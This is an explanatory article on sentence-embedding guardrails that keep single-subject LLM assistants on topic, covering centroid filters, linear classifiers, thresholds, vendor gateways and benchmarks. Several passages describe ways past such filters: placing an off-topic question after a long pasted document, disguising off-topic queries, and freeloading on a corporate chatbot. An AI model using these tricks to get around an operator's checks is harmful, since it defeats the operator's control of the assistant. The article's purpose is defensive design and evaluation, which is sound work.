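# Keeping an LLM assistant on topic with sentence embeddings: centroid filters and trained classifiers

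## What does an embedding filter do before the assistant answers?

An embedding filter checks each request before an AI assistant answers it and turns away those outside the assistant's subject. Many single-subject assistants are built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text that can respond to almost any question, even though the operator wants answers only about one subject, such as parcels or medical appointments. The filter converts each request into a sentence embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses those numbers to classify the request as on or off topic. One common design, the centroid filter, measures how similar the request's embedding is to the average embedding of a set of allowed examples. Another, the trained classifier, learns a boundary between allowed and refused requests from labelled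 examples of both. Either one usually takes little computation compared with the assistant, because the encoder (the model that produces the embedding) tends to be much smaller than the LLM.

### A question about ADHD at an export-control helpdesk

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built filters for a Japanese system that answers questions about export control, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country. Its proper users ask what kinds of satellites the rules cover, or where the regulations deal with laser oscillators. Among the questions it should turn away is "What kind of disorder is ADHD?", which is a reasonable thing to ask, but not there. In the centroid version of the filter the question goes through four steps:

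1. The encoder turns the question into an embedding.
2. The filter compares that embedding with the mean of the embeddings of 86 export-control questions, which the operator has computed in advance. The result is a single score.
3. The filter compares the score with a threshold, the value at which it changes from refusing to accepting.
4. Below the threshold, the user gets a refusal and the LLM never runs. Otherwise the question goes on to the LLM.

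The filter measures only closeness to questions about export control. It does not look up what ADHD is. A trained classifier changes only the second and third steps.

An operator can also respond to a low score in ways other than refusing. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful prompts that sits in the same position, lists asking the user to clarify, logging the prompt, routing it to a larger model and passing it to a human reviewer.

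### Which queries should it stop?

Topic and harm are separate questions, so there are four kinds of query. The two harmful examples below are invented.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic | Where are laser oscillators regulated? | How do I describe a controlled laser on the customs form so that nobody asks for a licence? |
| Off-topic | What kind of disorder is ADHD? | How do I get into my neighbour's e-mail account? |

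A topic filter should forward the first laser question and refuse both questions in the bottom row. It refuses the e-mail question for the same reason as the ADHD question, which is that it is off topic, regardless of harm. Blocking harmful prompts in this way is a side benefit for a narrow assistant. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) point out in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* that the prompts in several public collections of harmful test prompts are in effect off-topic for an assistant whose instructions confine it to a narrow domain.

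The smuggler's question concerns lasers, customs and licences, as the allowed examples do, so its embedding should land among theirs. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because the question may well be closer to the average than many innocent ones, and the filter would reject those first. The smuggler differs from an honest exporter in what they intend to do with the answer, and a set of allowed questions contains no information about that. Stopping such a query requires a classifier trained to detect harmful queries or a refusal by the LLM itself. This is arguably the kind of query that matters most for an export-control helpdesk, since people who want to evade the controls have good reason to ask about them.

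### Why operators filter

The first reason Rzepka and colleagues give is cost, because strangers can use the LLM behind a public helpdesk for free, at the operator's expense. Gizmodo reported in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* that developers noticed in 2026 that the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would write Python code, and that one of them connected it to a coding tool. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of free AI access diverted to unrelated work. The amount of money at stake is less clear. A law professor told Gizmodo that the stunt did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs, and an operator that receives few off-topic queries may save little by blocking them.

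Liability can matter even when off-topic queries are rare. A helpdesk that answers the ADHD question is close to giving medical advice, and Chua and colleagues name inadvertent medical or legal advice as the compliance risk of harmless off-topic prompts. A bill before the New York State Senate in March 2026 would make chatbot proprietors liable for such advice. According to Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, the bill applies to whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot and exempts developers who only license out the technology. The law firm Dechert (2026) adds that users could sue for actual damages, and that a notice saying "this is an AI" would not protect the operator.

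Scope also matters because an operator who has tested an assistant only on export control doesn't know how good its answers are on other topics.

### From a sentence to a score

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. The filter needs one vector for the whole query, so the encoder merges the token vectors in a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages them position by position, while other encoders keep only the vector of one token at the start or end of the text. The resulting vector typically has several hundred numbers or more. Two BERT-based encoders that Rzepka and colleagues tested produce 768, and two larger ones produce 1,024.

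Encoders also have a maximum input length. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a filter built partly on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular small encoder that represents each text as 384 numbers. This encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. In a set of prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, each with a passage followed by a question, the question began after the cut-off in 61 to 66% of cases. A user who pasted in a long customs document and then asked about ADHD would probably get past a topic filter that uses this encoder, because the filter would score only the document.

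Most filters next scale the vector to length 1 by dividing it by its own length, which keeps its direction and discards its size. The score is then the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

When both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1 and the cosine similarity is just the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

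Suppose an encoder produced three numbers instead of several hundred, and the ADHD question had only two tokens, with vectors (−3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2). Their mean is (−1, 2, 2). Its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the scaled embedding is (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). If the average of the allowed examples, scaled in the same way, is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), the similarity is

$$-\tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{2}{9} = \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 0.44.$$

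A laser question with the embedding (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) would score 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter forwards the laser question and refuses the other. The value 0.7 is specific to this example. Some encoders give even unrelated texts a high similarity, so a threshold that suits one encoder can be useless with another.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 queries reach a filter, 60 of them legitimate and 40 that it should block.

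| | Forwarded | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Should be blocked | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The 6 legitimate queries that the filter blocked, 10% of all legitimate queries, are false refusals. The 8 queries that it should have blocked but let through are misses. The refusal rate, which papers on classifiers call recall, is the share of queries that the filter blocked out of those it should have blocked, here 32 of 40, or 80%. A high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a filter works well, since a filter that blocked every query would score 100%.

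The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how many queries are off-topic. If only 2% of 10,000 queries were off-topic, the same filter would correctly refuse 160 off-topic queries and wrongly refuse 980 legitimate ones, so about six in seven refusals would be mistakes. This share is much lower on test sets with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic queries.

All of these figures change with the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not, because it measures only how well the scores rank the queries. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one legitimate query and one that deserves a block, in which the legitimate query has the higher score. Here there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs, so if the legitimate query scores higher in 2,208 of them, the ROC-AUC is 0.92. Random scores would give about 0.5. The table above is not enough to calculate the ROC-AUC. It shows only that at least 54 ×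 32 = 1,728 pairs are ordered correctly and at least 6 × 8 = 48 are ordered wrongly, so the ROC-AUC could lie anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98.

A filter can have a good ROC-AUC and still miss most off-topic prompts at its chosen threshold. Chua and colleagues tried a simple filter that thresholds the cosine similarity between the user's prompt and the assistant's written instructions. Its ROC-AUC was 0.89, which means the scores separated on-topic from off-topic prompts fairly well, but at the chosen threshold it caught only 42% of the off-topic ones.

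### Keyword lists and LLM judges

A keyword list is faster still and anyone can read it. Rzepka and colleagues describe its usual weakness, which is that synonyms, spelling variants and paraphrases get around it. To work as a topic filter, a list of forbidden words would also have to cover every subject except export control. A list of required words might reject "Can I take my telescope to Korea?" because the question contains none of them, and it would accept the ADHD question with "laser" typed in front.

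A more expensive option is to have a second LLM judge each query. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* describes such a check. The operator describes the permitted business in ordinary sentences (the example is an online shop's customer support, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions). An LLM compares each query with this description and returns its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the query is off topic. The check flags the query if the confidence reaches a threshold set by the operator, 0.7 in the example. The operator doesn't need to collect sample queries and can change the scope by editing the description, but every query requires an extra LLM call before the assistant starts on it.

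LLM judges were already accurate in 2024. When Chua and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 17,201 synthetic pairs of instructions and user prompts, it caught 99% of the off-topic prompts, and 95% of the prompts it flagged were off-topic. The larger GPT-4o had written the test prompts, which may have made them easier for GPT-4o mini than real traffic. Even so, the main reasons to use an embedding filter instead of a judge are cost and speed.

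### How well do models keep to a scope unaided?

The operator can also skip the separate filter and use the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, to tell the assistant to refuse other subjects. This is the easiest option to set up, but it saves less money because the LLM still has to read each query it refuses.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments, each with permitted and forbidden behaviour spelled out. Every assistant received 50 on-topic questions per language, in English, Chinese and Hindi, and 3,351 plain off-topic questions per language, taken from a well-known bank of multiple-choice exam questions. The authors then had a Llama model rewrite the exam questions to look like the assistant's normal business. In one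 example, a request to turn a mixed number into an improper fraction became a compliance audit of "Ms. Johnson's mixed-number transaction". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate on on-topic questions and the average of the two refusal rates. These are some of the English results, in percent:

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Overall |
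|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated are highly unsafe in this respect. That is fair for the open-weight models, which anybody can download, but too harsh on the best closed models of 2025, which got nearly everything right. The disguises may also make off-topic queries harder for embedding filters to catch. On a two-dimensional map of the queries, the centre of the off-topic group moved towards the on-topic centre after the rewriting, although such maps distort distances and Lei and colleagues did not test a filter.

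The wording of the prompt strongly affects the results. When Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each query telling the model to go back to its system prompt, the overall score of Llama 3.3 (70B) rose from 54 to 95. The same sentence cut the acceptance rate of Gemma-3 (27B) on legitimate questions from 74% to 37%. The contrast is even sharper in *PVDetector* (2026), where Llama 3.1 (8B), the weakest model in the table above, refused 99% of questions from the same exam bank while accepting 99.6% of on-topic ones. That test required the model to begin each reply with an explicit yes or no on whether it would answer, which probably explains part of the gap, though the assigned roles also differed.

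Newer models follow a single policy well but do much worse when a request involves several. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the policies of 30 invented companies. The five models in that comparison mishandled 2.4 to 4.2% of requests that involved one policy and 15.9 to 49.3% of those that involved several. Many of the latter mixed permitted and forbidden parts, such as a product question that also asked for personal health advice, and the right response was to answer the permitted part and decline the rest. GPT-5.5 got 13% of these mixed requests wrong. An embedding filter that gives one verdict per query cannot handle them correctly by itself, because it must either forward the forbidden part or refuse the permitted one.

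## How does a centroid filter decide?

If the embeddings of the on-topic examples are e₁, e₂ and so on up to the N-th, the centroid is their average:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

The score of a query with embedding q is its cosine similarity to C,

$$S(q) = \frac{q \cdot C}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert C \rVert},$$

and the filter accepts the query if S(q) is at least the threshold T. Rzepka and colleagues used exactly this rule, with N = 86.

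The centroid C depends only on on-topic questions, which helps because no list of examples could cover every off-topic subject. But Rzepka and colleagues chose the threshold T that gave the highest accuracy on 172 examples, made up of the 86 on-topic questions and 86 questions from the Japanese Safety Boundary Test, which stood for everything the filter should refuse. Their centroid filter therefore used as many refused examples as the trained classifier they compared it with. Those examples set only the threshold in the centroid filter, whereas in a trained classifier they also help set the direction along which it measures queries. An operator who has only on-topic questions can still choose T so that, say, 95% of them pass, but this controls false refusals and does not measure how many off-topic questions get through.

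### A worked example with four numbers

Most positions in a real embedding have no readable meaning. Suppose instead that there are only four, which measure how much a text has the form of a question and how much it concerns export control, cooking and medicine. The operator has two on-topic examples and two off-topic ones, all with length 1:

| Example | Question form | Export control | Cooking | Medicine | Score |
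|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you tell me whether this laser needs a licence? | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Which lasers need a licence? | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Could you tell me how long to boil an egg? | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.566 |
| How long do eggs take to boil? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.424 |

The centroid of the two laser questions is (0.7, 0.7, 0, 0), and its length is √0.98, or about 0.990. The dot product of the first egg question with the centroid is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and dividing by 0.990 gives 0.566. Any threshold above 0.566 and up to 0.990 classifies all four examples correctly. A threshold of 0.778 is midway between the two values.

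The egg questions have nothing to do with exports and score well above 0 only because they are questions. The on-topic examples are questions too, so question form counts as much as export control in the centroid. A medical question at (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) scores 0.424, and the filter refuses it even though the operator supplied no medical examples, which is the benefit of measuring closeness to the allowed topic. But a follow-up such as "And the second one?", at (1, 0, 0, 0), and the bare search phrase "laser oscillator licence", at (0, 1, 0, 0), both score 0.707. The filter refuses both at a threshold of 0.778, and no other threshold would accept one and refuse the other. A trained classifier could learn from the egg questions that question form doesn't indicate the topic.

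### What the mean leaves out

If all the embeddings have length 1, then q·C is simply the average of the query's cosine similarities to the N examples. So

$$S(q) = \frac{\text{average similarity of } q \text{ to the examples}}{\lVert C \rVert}.$$

The denominator is the same for every query, so ranking queries by their similarity to the centroid gives the same order as ranking them by their average similarity to all the examples. A query that closely matches three examples but resembles none of the other 83 has a low average.

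The denominator, which is the centroid's length, does affect how high the scores are. Its square equals the average similarity over all pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself. In the toy example this is (1 + 1 + 0.96 + 0.96)/4 = 0.98. If a larger and more varied set had an average of 0.6, the centroid's length would be 0.775, and a query with an average similarity of only 0.465 to the examples would score 0.60. A threshold chosen for average similarity therefore doesn't suit cosine similarity to the centroid, even with the same encoder.

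The loss is worst when an assistant covers unlike subjects. Suppose that the operator extends the helpdesk to the staff canteen, so that the two egg questions become on-topic. The mean of all four examples is (0.7, 0.35, 0.35, 0). This table compares three ways of scoring a query against the same four examples:

| Query | Embedding | Mean of all four | Nearer of two subject means | Nearest single example |
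|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which lasers need a licence? | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.816 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Laser licences? | (0.28, 0.96, 0, 0) | 0.621 | 0.877 | 0.936 |
| Could you tell me what ADHD is? | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.653 | 0.566 | 0.640 |

With a single mean, the ADHD question scores higher than the terse laser question, so any threshold that accepts the laser question also accepts the ADHD question. The highest-scoring queries mix exports and cooking about equally, such as whether a pressure cooker needs an export licence. The problem gets worse with more subjects. If the subjects had nothing in common, not even question form, a typical question's similarity to the joint mean would fall from 0.71 with two equally represented subjects to 0.5 with four.

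### One mean per subject, or the examples themselves

One remedy is to compute a centroid for each subject and use the highest similarity. Mjaaland, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education* to sort answers to a physics-education survey. They averaged the embeddings of a few hand-picked answers per category and assigned each new answer to the category with the most similar centroid. Using 1 to 2% of the survey's 2,899 answers as examples, they found high agreement with human coders when every answer had to belong to one of the categories, but lower agreement when an answer could belong to none. This is a bad sign for topic filters, which always have to handle messages that may fit none of their subjects, although fine-tuning the encoder on a small amount of extra data improved the result.

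An operator who uses several centroids has to know the subjects or run a clustering algorithm to find them. An exemplar filter avoids this step by comparing the query with each stored example and taking the highest similarity. This requires more comparisons, but according to Rzepka and colleagues, search libraries can go through thousands of stored embeddings in less than a millisecond, so speed is rarely a good reason to prefer the mean.

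The main drawback of an exemplar filter is its sensitivity to single bad examples. If "Could you help me with something?" ends up among 86 allowed questions, it contributes only about 1% of the mean in a centroid filter, but in an exemplar filter it may closely match any politely worded request. A compromise is to average the query's similarities to its k closest examples. With k = 1 this is the nearest-example rule, and with k = N, the total number of examples, it ranks queries exactly as the centroid filter does. Values in between let a small group of similar examples admit a query while limiting the effect of any one of them.

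### How current products implement it

Commercial products tend to store individual phrases instead of a mean. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* and WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* describe filters for gateways, the programs that pass an application's requests on to an LLM. In all three, the operator writes a list of allowed phrases, a list of denied phrases, or both. The gateway blocks any request close enough to a denied phrase. If there is an allow list, it also blocks any request that is not close enough to at least one allowed phrase. API7's and Kong's products block requests that match both lists. Only the allow list makes the gateway a topic filter, because a deny list alone lets through every subject the operator did not think of.

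The three products differ in which text they score. Kong's gateway checks only the latest user message by default. API7's checks up to eight user messages, newest first, and scores each one separately, because unrelated history could dilute the score of a short violation. In the toy example, suppose a user asks the two laser questions and then the medical question at (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), and the embedding of the whole conversation is the average of the three messages' embeddings. The conversation scores 0.936 and passes, while the medical question alone scores 0.424. WSO2's filter embeds the entire request as one string unless the operator specifies where the prompt is, so unrelated text can dilute its scores in the same way.

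Scoring messages one at a time creates the opposite problem, because the filter can block a reply like "ok, thanks" that has no topic. Under API7's rules, one message that matches no allowed phrase blocks the whole request. API7 advises operators to include such short replies when they choose the threshold.

WSO2 sets a default threshold of 0.65 for both lists. API7 has no default and requires the operator to choose, which seems wise given the results for its own example of a topic filter. The example's allow list has three customer-support phrases, such as "how do I get a refund for my order", and a threshold of 0.3. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports that support requests tested against this list scored between 0.309 and 0.574, and off-topic requests scored 0.180 or less. The encoder was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which WSO2 also uses in its sample configuration.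 At WSO2's default of 0.65, the filter would have refused all of those support requests. Even at 0.3, the lowest-scoring one, a question about the status of an order, passed by only 0.009.

Other tools present the same comparison as routing. The operator defines named routes, each with a list of example phrases, and the software sends each query to the route it matches best. A topic filter is then a router with one route, and it refuses any query that doesn't match. In *Semantic Router*, a 2024 blog post about the open-source library of that name, Needham built a chatbot meant to discuss only data-streaming software such as Apache Kafka. It had eight example questions and rejected "Tell me about Cristiano Ronaldo". One of the eight appears twice in the list, which gives that question double weight in any average.

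By default, Aurelio AI's library retrieves five matches, groups their scores by route and takes the mean within each route, according to its reference page, *semantic_router.routers.base*. With one route, this is the k-closest rule with k = 5. Redis' *Semantic Router*, a separate program, also averages by default but lets the operator use the smallest value or the sum. It uses distances, where lower means closer, and its default threshold is 0.5. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails searches for the nearest stored examples and by default uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens.

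Version 1.0 of the Semantic Router library, from October 2026, removed the default thresholds. Earlier versions had one for each encoder, such as 0.3 for OpenAI's and 0.5 for a local alternative. Aurelio AI's *Migrating from 0.x to 1.0* explains that unless the operator sets a threshold, the library now always picks the best-matching route, however weak the match. If the only route is the allowed topic, every question passes the filter. After the upgrade, a chatbot like Needham's would therefore answer questions about Ronaldo until somebody added a threshold.

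The library can also choose thresholds from labelled queries, and here too it needs examples that it should reject. Aurelio AI's *Threshold Optimization* demonstrates the older procedure, a random search over one threshold per route, with four routes and 66 queries. Without the seven queries that belong to no route, lowering a threshold would never turn a correct rejection into an error, and the search could push the thresholds towards zero. The search moved the thresholds from 0.5 to between 0.05 and 0.32 and raised accuracy from 35% to 89%. That gain was measured on the same queries that the search used, so accuracy on new queries may well be lower.

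Version 1.0 instead learns to convert the raw score into a probability that the chosen route is right. The sample in Aurelio AI's *semantic-router 1.2.0* (2026) uses 18 labelled queries for this, six of which belong to no route. These queries must differ from the phrases stored in the routes. A stored phrase matches itself with a similarity near 1, so including it would make ordinary queries look like weak matches.

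### Why a threshold does not carry over to another encoder

With some encoders, even two unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Many encoders use only a narrow range of the available directions, which is called anisotropy, so the embeddings of all texts share a large common component. In the toy example, question form acts as this common component.

Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a common part, identical for all texts, and an individual part at a right angle to it. Let γ be the squared length of the common part and s the cosine similarity between the individual parts of two texts. Then the cosine similarity of the full embeddings is

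$$\cos(a,b) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s.$$

Unrelated texts have s near 0, so their similarity is about γ, which might be 0.16 with one encoder and 0.64 with another. A score of 0.6 means s = 0.52 with the first encoder, a substantial resemblance, but s = −0.11 with the second, so the two texts are less alike than a random pair. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 would work sensibly with the first encoder and accept almost everything with the second. Because the score rises with s in both cases, two encoders with the same values of s would rank all queries identically and have the same ROC-AUC, differing only in the useful threshold.

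Real encoders do not fit this formula exactly, but their scores differ about as much. In September 2026 API7 ran the same requests through five encoders and compared the requests with short deny lists on subjects such as weapons and drugs. The English part of the test had 15 ordinary requests on unrelated subjects, 25 ordinary requests on related subjects and 75 requests that the filter should block.

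| Encoder | Should be blocked, median score | Ordinary and unrelated, highest score | Ordinary but related, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.487 | 0.198 | 0.462 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.448 | 0.228 | 0.498 |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.664 | 0.459 | 0.657 |
| bge-m3 | 0.600 | 0.480 | 0.629 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.676 |

With text-embedding-3-large, no ordinary request scored as high as 0.6. With bge-m3, 0.6 is exactly the median score for requests that the filter should block, and with gemini-embedding-001 some ordinary requests scored above it. A threshold of 0.55 would refuse none of the 40 ordinary requests with text-embedding-3-large and 55% of them with gemini-embedding-001. Before version 1.0, API7's product had a default threshold of 0.75. All five medians are below that, so with any of these encoders a deny list using the old default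 would have missed at least half of the English requests it should have blocked. This is a small test by a vendor, and the exact numbers depend on its lists, but the differences between encoders are too large to be explained by a few unusual requests.

The language of a request also affects its score. When API7 kept the English lists and switched to Chinese requests, the median score for requests that the filter should block fell from 0.487 to 0.378 with text-embedding-3-large but rose slightly with bge-m3.

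An operator can remove part of the common component by averaging the embeddings of a broad sample of texts and subtracting that average from every example and query. In the toy example, subtracting (0.7, 0, 0, 0) lowers the scores of both egg questions to 0 and leaves those of the laser questions at 0.986 or more. The rule that Rzepka and colleagues used doesn't include this step, and adding it would require a new threshold. Replacing the encoder would also require a new threshold. Mjaaland and colleagues note that vectors from different encoders are not comparable in general, so the operator would also have to embed every stored example again.

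## What does a trained classifier learn that a centroid does not?

A trained classifier can learn to ignore features that the accepted and refused examples share, such as question form in the toy example. When embeddings have length 1, a centroid filter and a linear classifier differ only in their choice of weights and cut-off.

### The same rule with different weights

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and accepts the query if the total is high enough. If w is the list of weights and c the cut-off, it accepts when

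$$w \cdot q \ge c.$$

Software usually writes this as w·q + b ≥ 0, with b = −c. A centroid filter accepts when q·C/(‖q‖‖C‖) ≥ T. The query has length 1, so ‖q‖ drops out, and multiplying both sides by ‖C‖ gives

$$C \cdot q \ge T\,\lVert C \rVert.$$

This is a linear classifier with w = C and c = T‖C‖. In the toy example, the weights are (0.7, 0.7, 0, 0), and the threshold of 0.778 becomes a cut-off of 0.77.

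The conversion also works in reverse. Dividing w·q ≥ c by ‖w‖ shows that a linear classifier accepts every query whose cosine similarity to w is at least c/‖w‖. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere, and the plane w·q = c slices off a round cap containing the queries the classifier accepts. Training can move the cap and resize it, but can't alter its round shape or produce two separate caps.

Both filters that Rzepka and colleagues compared fit this description, since their trained classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) with a flat boundary. They scaled the embeddings to length 1 only for the SVM. The equivalence still holds because the cosine formula scales each query anyway, but any longer embeddings among the 86 examples would have counted for more in the mean.

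### Five ways to choose the weights

Write m₊ for the mean of the accepted examples and m₋ for the mean of the refused ones.

| Rule | Weights w | What these weights maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | m₊ | Average similarity to the accepted examples |
| Difference of means | m₊ − m₋ | Gap between the average scores of the two classes |
| Linear discriminant analysis | S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋) | That gap, relative to the spread of scores within each class |
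| Logistic regression | Found numerically | Probability assigned to the correct labels |
| Linear SVM | Found numerically | Distance from the boundary to the nearest examples |

The difference of means follows from asking which mean a query is closer to. Expanding the squares in ‖q − m₊‖² ≤ ‖q − m₋‖² and cancelling ‖q‖² leaves

$$(m_+ - m_-)\cdot q \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(\lVert m_+\rVert^2 - \lVert m_-\rVert^2\right).$$

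The mean of the laser questions is (0.7, 0.7, 0, 0) and the mean of the egg questions is (0.7, 0, 0.7, 0). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the entries for question form and gives (0, 0.7, −0.7, 0), which has the same direction as (0, 1, −1, 0). The cut-off is 0 because the two means are equally long. A two-centroid filter that compares cosine similarities does the same thing, except that it scales each mean to length 1 before subtracting.

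In principle, an operator could estimate the mean to subtract from unlabelled traffic, provided that it contains enough off-topic queries. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) points out that if a fraction π of a mixed sample is of the refused kind, subtracting the mean of the whole sample from m₊ gives π(m₊ − m₋), which has the same direction as m₊ − m₋. Some such reference is necessary because, as Kadadekar also proves, safe examples alone don't determine the direction that separates safe from unsafe ones.

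Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also accounts for how much the examples vary. According to Zhang (2026), in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, the statistician Ronald Fisher asked in 1936 which weighted sum of several measurements best separates two groups relative to the variation within them. This means maximising

$$J(w) = \frac{\bigl(w\cdot(m_+ - m_-)\bigr)^2}{w^{\top} S\, w},$$

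where S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each position varies within a class and how far each pair of positions varies together. The solution is w = S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋). Suppose the two means differ by 0.2 in each of two unrelated positions, but the first position has four times the variance of the second. The difference of means weights them equally, whereas LDA gives the noisy position a quarter of the other's weight.

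The correction is hard to estimate for embeddings. With 768 positions, S is a 768 × 768 table, and it would have no inverse if estimated from Rzepka and colleagues' 172 examples. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to each entry on its diagonal. The toy example needs the same remedy, and LDA then also gives (0, 1, −1, 0).

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability that the query is acceptable, 1/(1 + e^−(w·q + b)). Let yᵢ be +1 for an accepted example and −1 for a refused one. Training then minimises

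$$\sum_i \log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot e_i+b)}\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the logistic loss. An example that scores 2 on the correct side of the boundary adds 0.13 to it, one on the boundary adds 0.69, and one that scores 2 on the wrong side adds 2.13. The second term keeps the weights small. If a plane separates the examples perfectly, the weights would otherwise grow without limit, because doubling them all would always reduce the loss.

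An SVM leaves the widest possible empty band between the classes. Real examples often make a completely empty band impossible or very narrow, so the soft-margin version, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1995, allows violations at a price A:

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + A\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot e_i+b)\bigr).$$

The band is 2/‖w‖ wide, so smaller weights make it wider. An example adds no penalty if it is on the correct side of the boundary and outside the band. In the toy example, the closest questions from opposite classes are the two that begin with "Could you tell me", at (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). The SVM's weights point along their difference, (0, 0.6, −0.6, 0), which is again the direction (0, 1, −1, 0). The other two questions could move further from the boundary without changing the result.

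In three of these rules, w is a weighted sum of the accepted examples minus a weighted sum of the refused ones, and the rules differ only in how they weight each example. The difference of means gives all members of a class the same weight. Logistic regression weights each example by the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so examples it already classifies confidently hardly matter. The SVM gives a weight of zero to every example beyond the edge of the band. If an operator penalises a large w very heavily and has equal numbers of accepted and refused examples, both logistic regression and the SVM turn into the difference of means. A trained classifier with strong regularisation may therefore be little more than a two-centroid filter.

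All the trained rules agree in the toy example because exports and cooking play symmetrical roles in it. On real data they differ, though often only slightly. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent truth internally, found that a difference of means with the covariance correction was about as accurate as logistic regression. The two methods' directions can still differ, because logistic regression tilts its weights away from features that interfere with the one of interest.

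### The cut-off can matter more than the direction

Zhang compared the rules on simulated data with two measurements per case. When two groups of 100 had the same covariance, the directions found by logistic regression and the SVM were within 3° of LDA's. Zhang then made the groups unequal, with 80 cases in one and 320 in the other, and stretched them along different axes. LDA's direction was 11° away from the direction computed from the unweighted sum of the two groups' covariance matrices, while logistic regression and the SVM stayed within 1° of that direction. Yet all of them had an ROC-AUC of about 0.93.

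Moving the cut-off made a larger difference. With the same weights, a cut-off midway between the two groups' average scores misclassified 18.5% of cases, and the cut-off with the fewest expected errors misclassified 13.0%. But errors in the smaller group rose from 1 in 80 to 18 in 80. If that group were the off-topic queries, the more accurate filter would have let through 18 times as many. Two simulated measurements are much simpler than a real embedding, but any filter can miss more of the smaller group when its cut-off maximises accuracy on unbalanced examples.

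### What has to be true of the queries

A single centroid is the ideal rule under one particular assumption, which is that on-topic queries cluster evenly around one direction and all other queries are spread uniformly over the sphere. The standard model of such a cluster is the von Mises–Fisher distribution. *Local depth-based classification of directional data* (2026) describes it as the counterpart, for vectors of length 1, of the normal distribution. It has the density

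$$f(q) = k(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot q},$$

where μ is the central direction, κ measures how tightly the queries gather around it and k(κ) makes the total probability 1. With κ = 0 the distribution is uniform. The centroid's length gives an idea of κ, since, as *Probabilistic Spherical Discriminant Analysis* (2022) notes, the mean of a cluster gets longer, approaching 1, as the cluster tightens.

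Sevetlidis, Pavlidis and Gasteratos (2025), in *Angular Regularization for Positive-Unlabeled Learning on the Hypersphere*, derive the best rule for this case. The uniform density is the same everywhere, so dividing the on-topic density by it and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{f(q)}{\text{uniform density}} = \kappa\,\mu\cdot q + \text{constant}.$$

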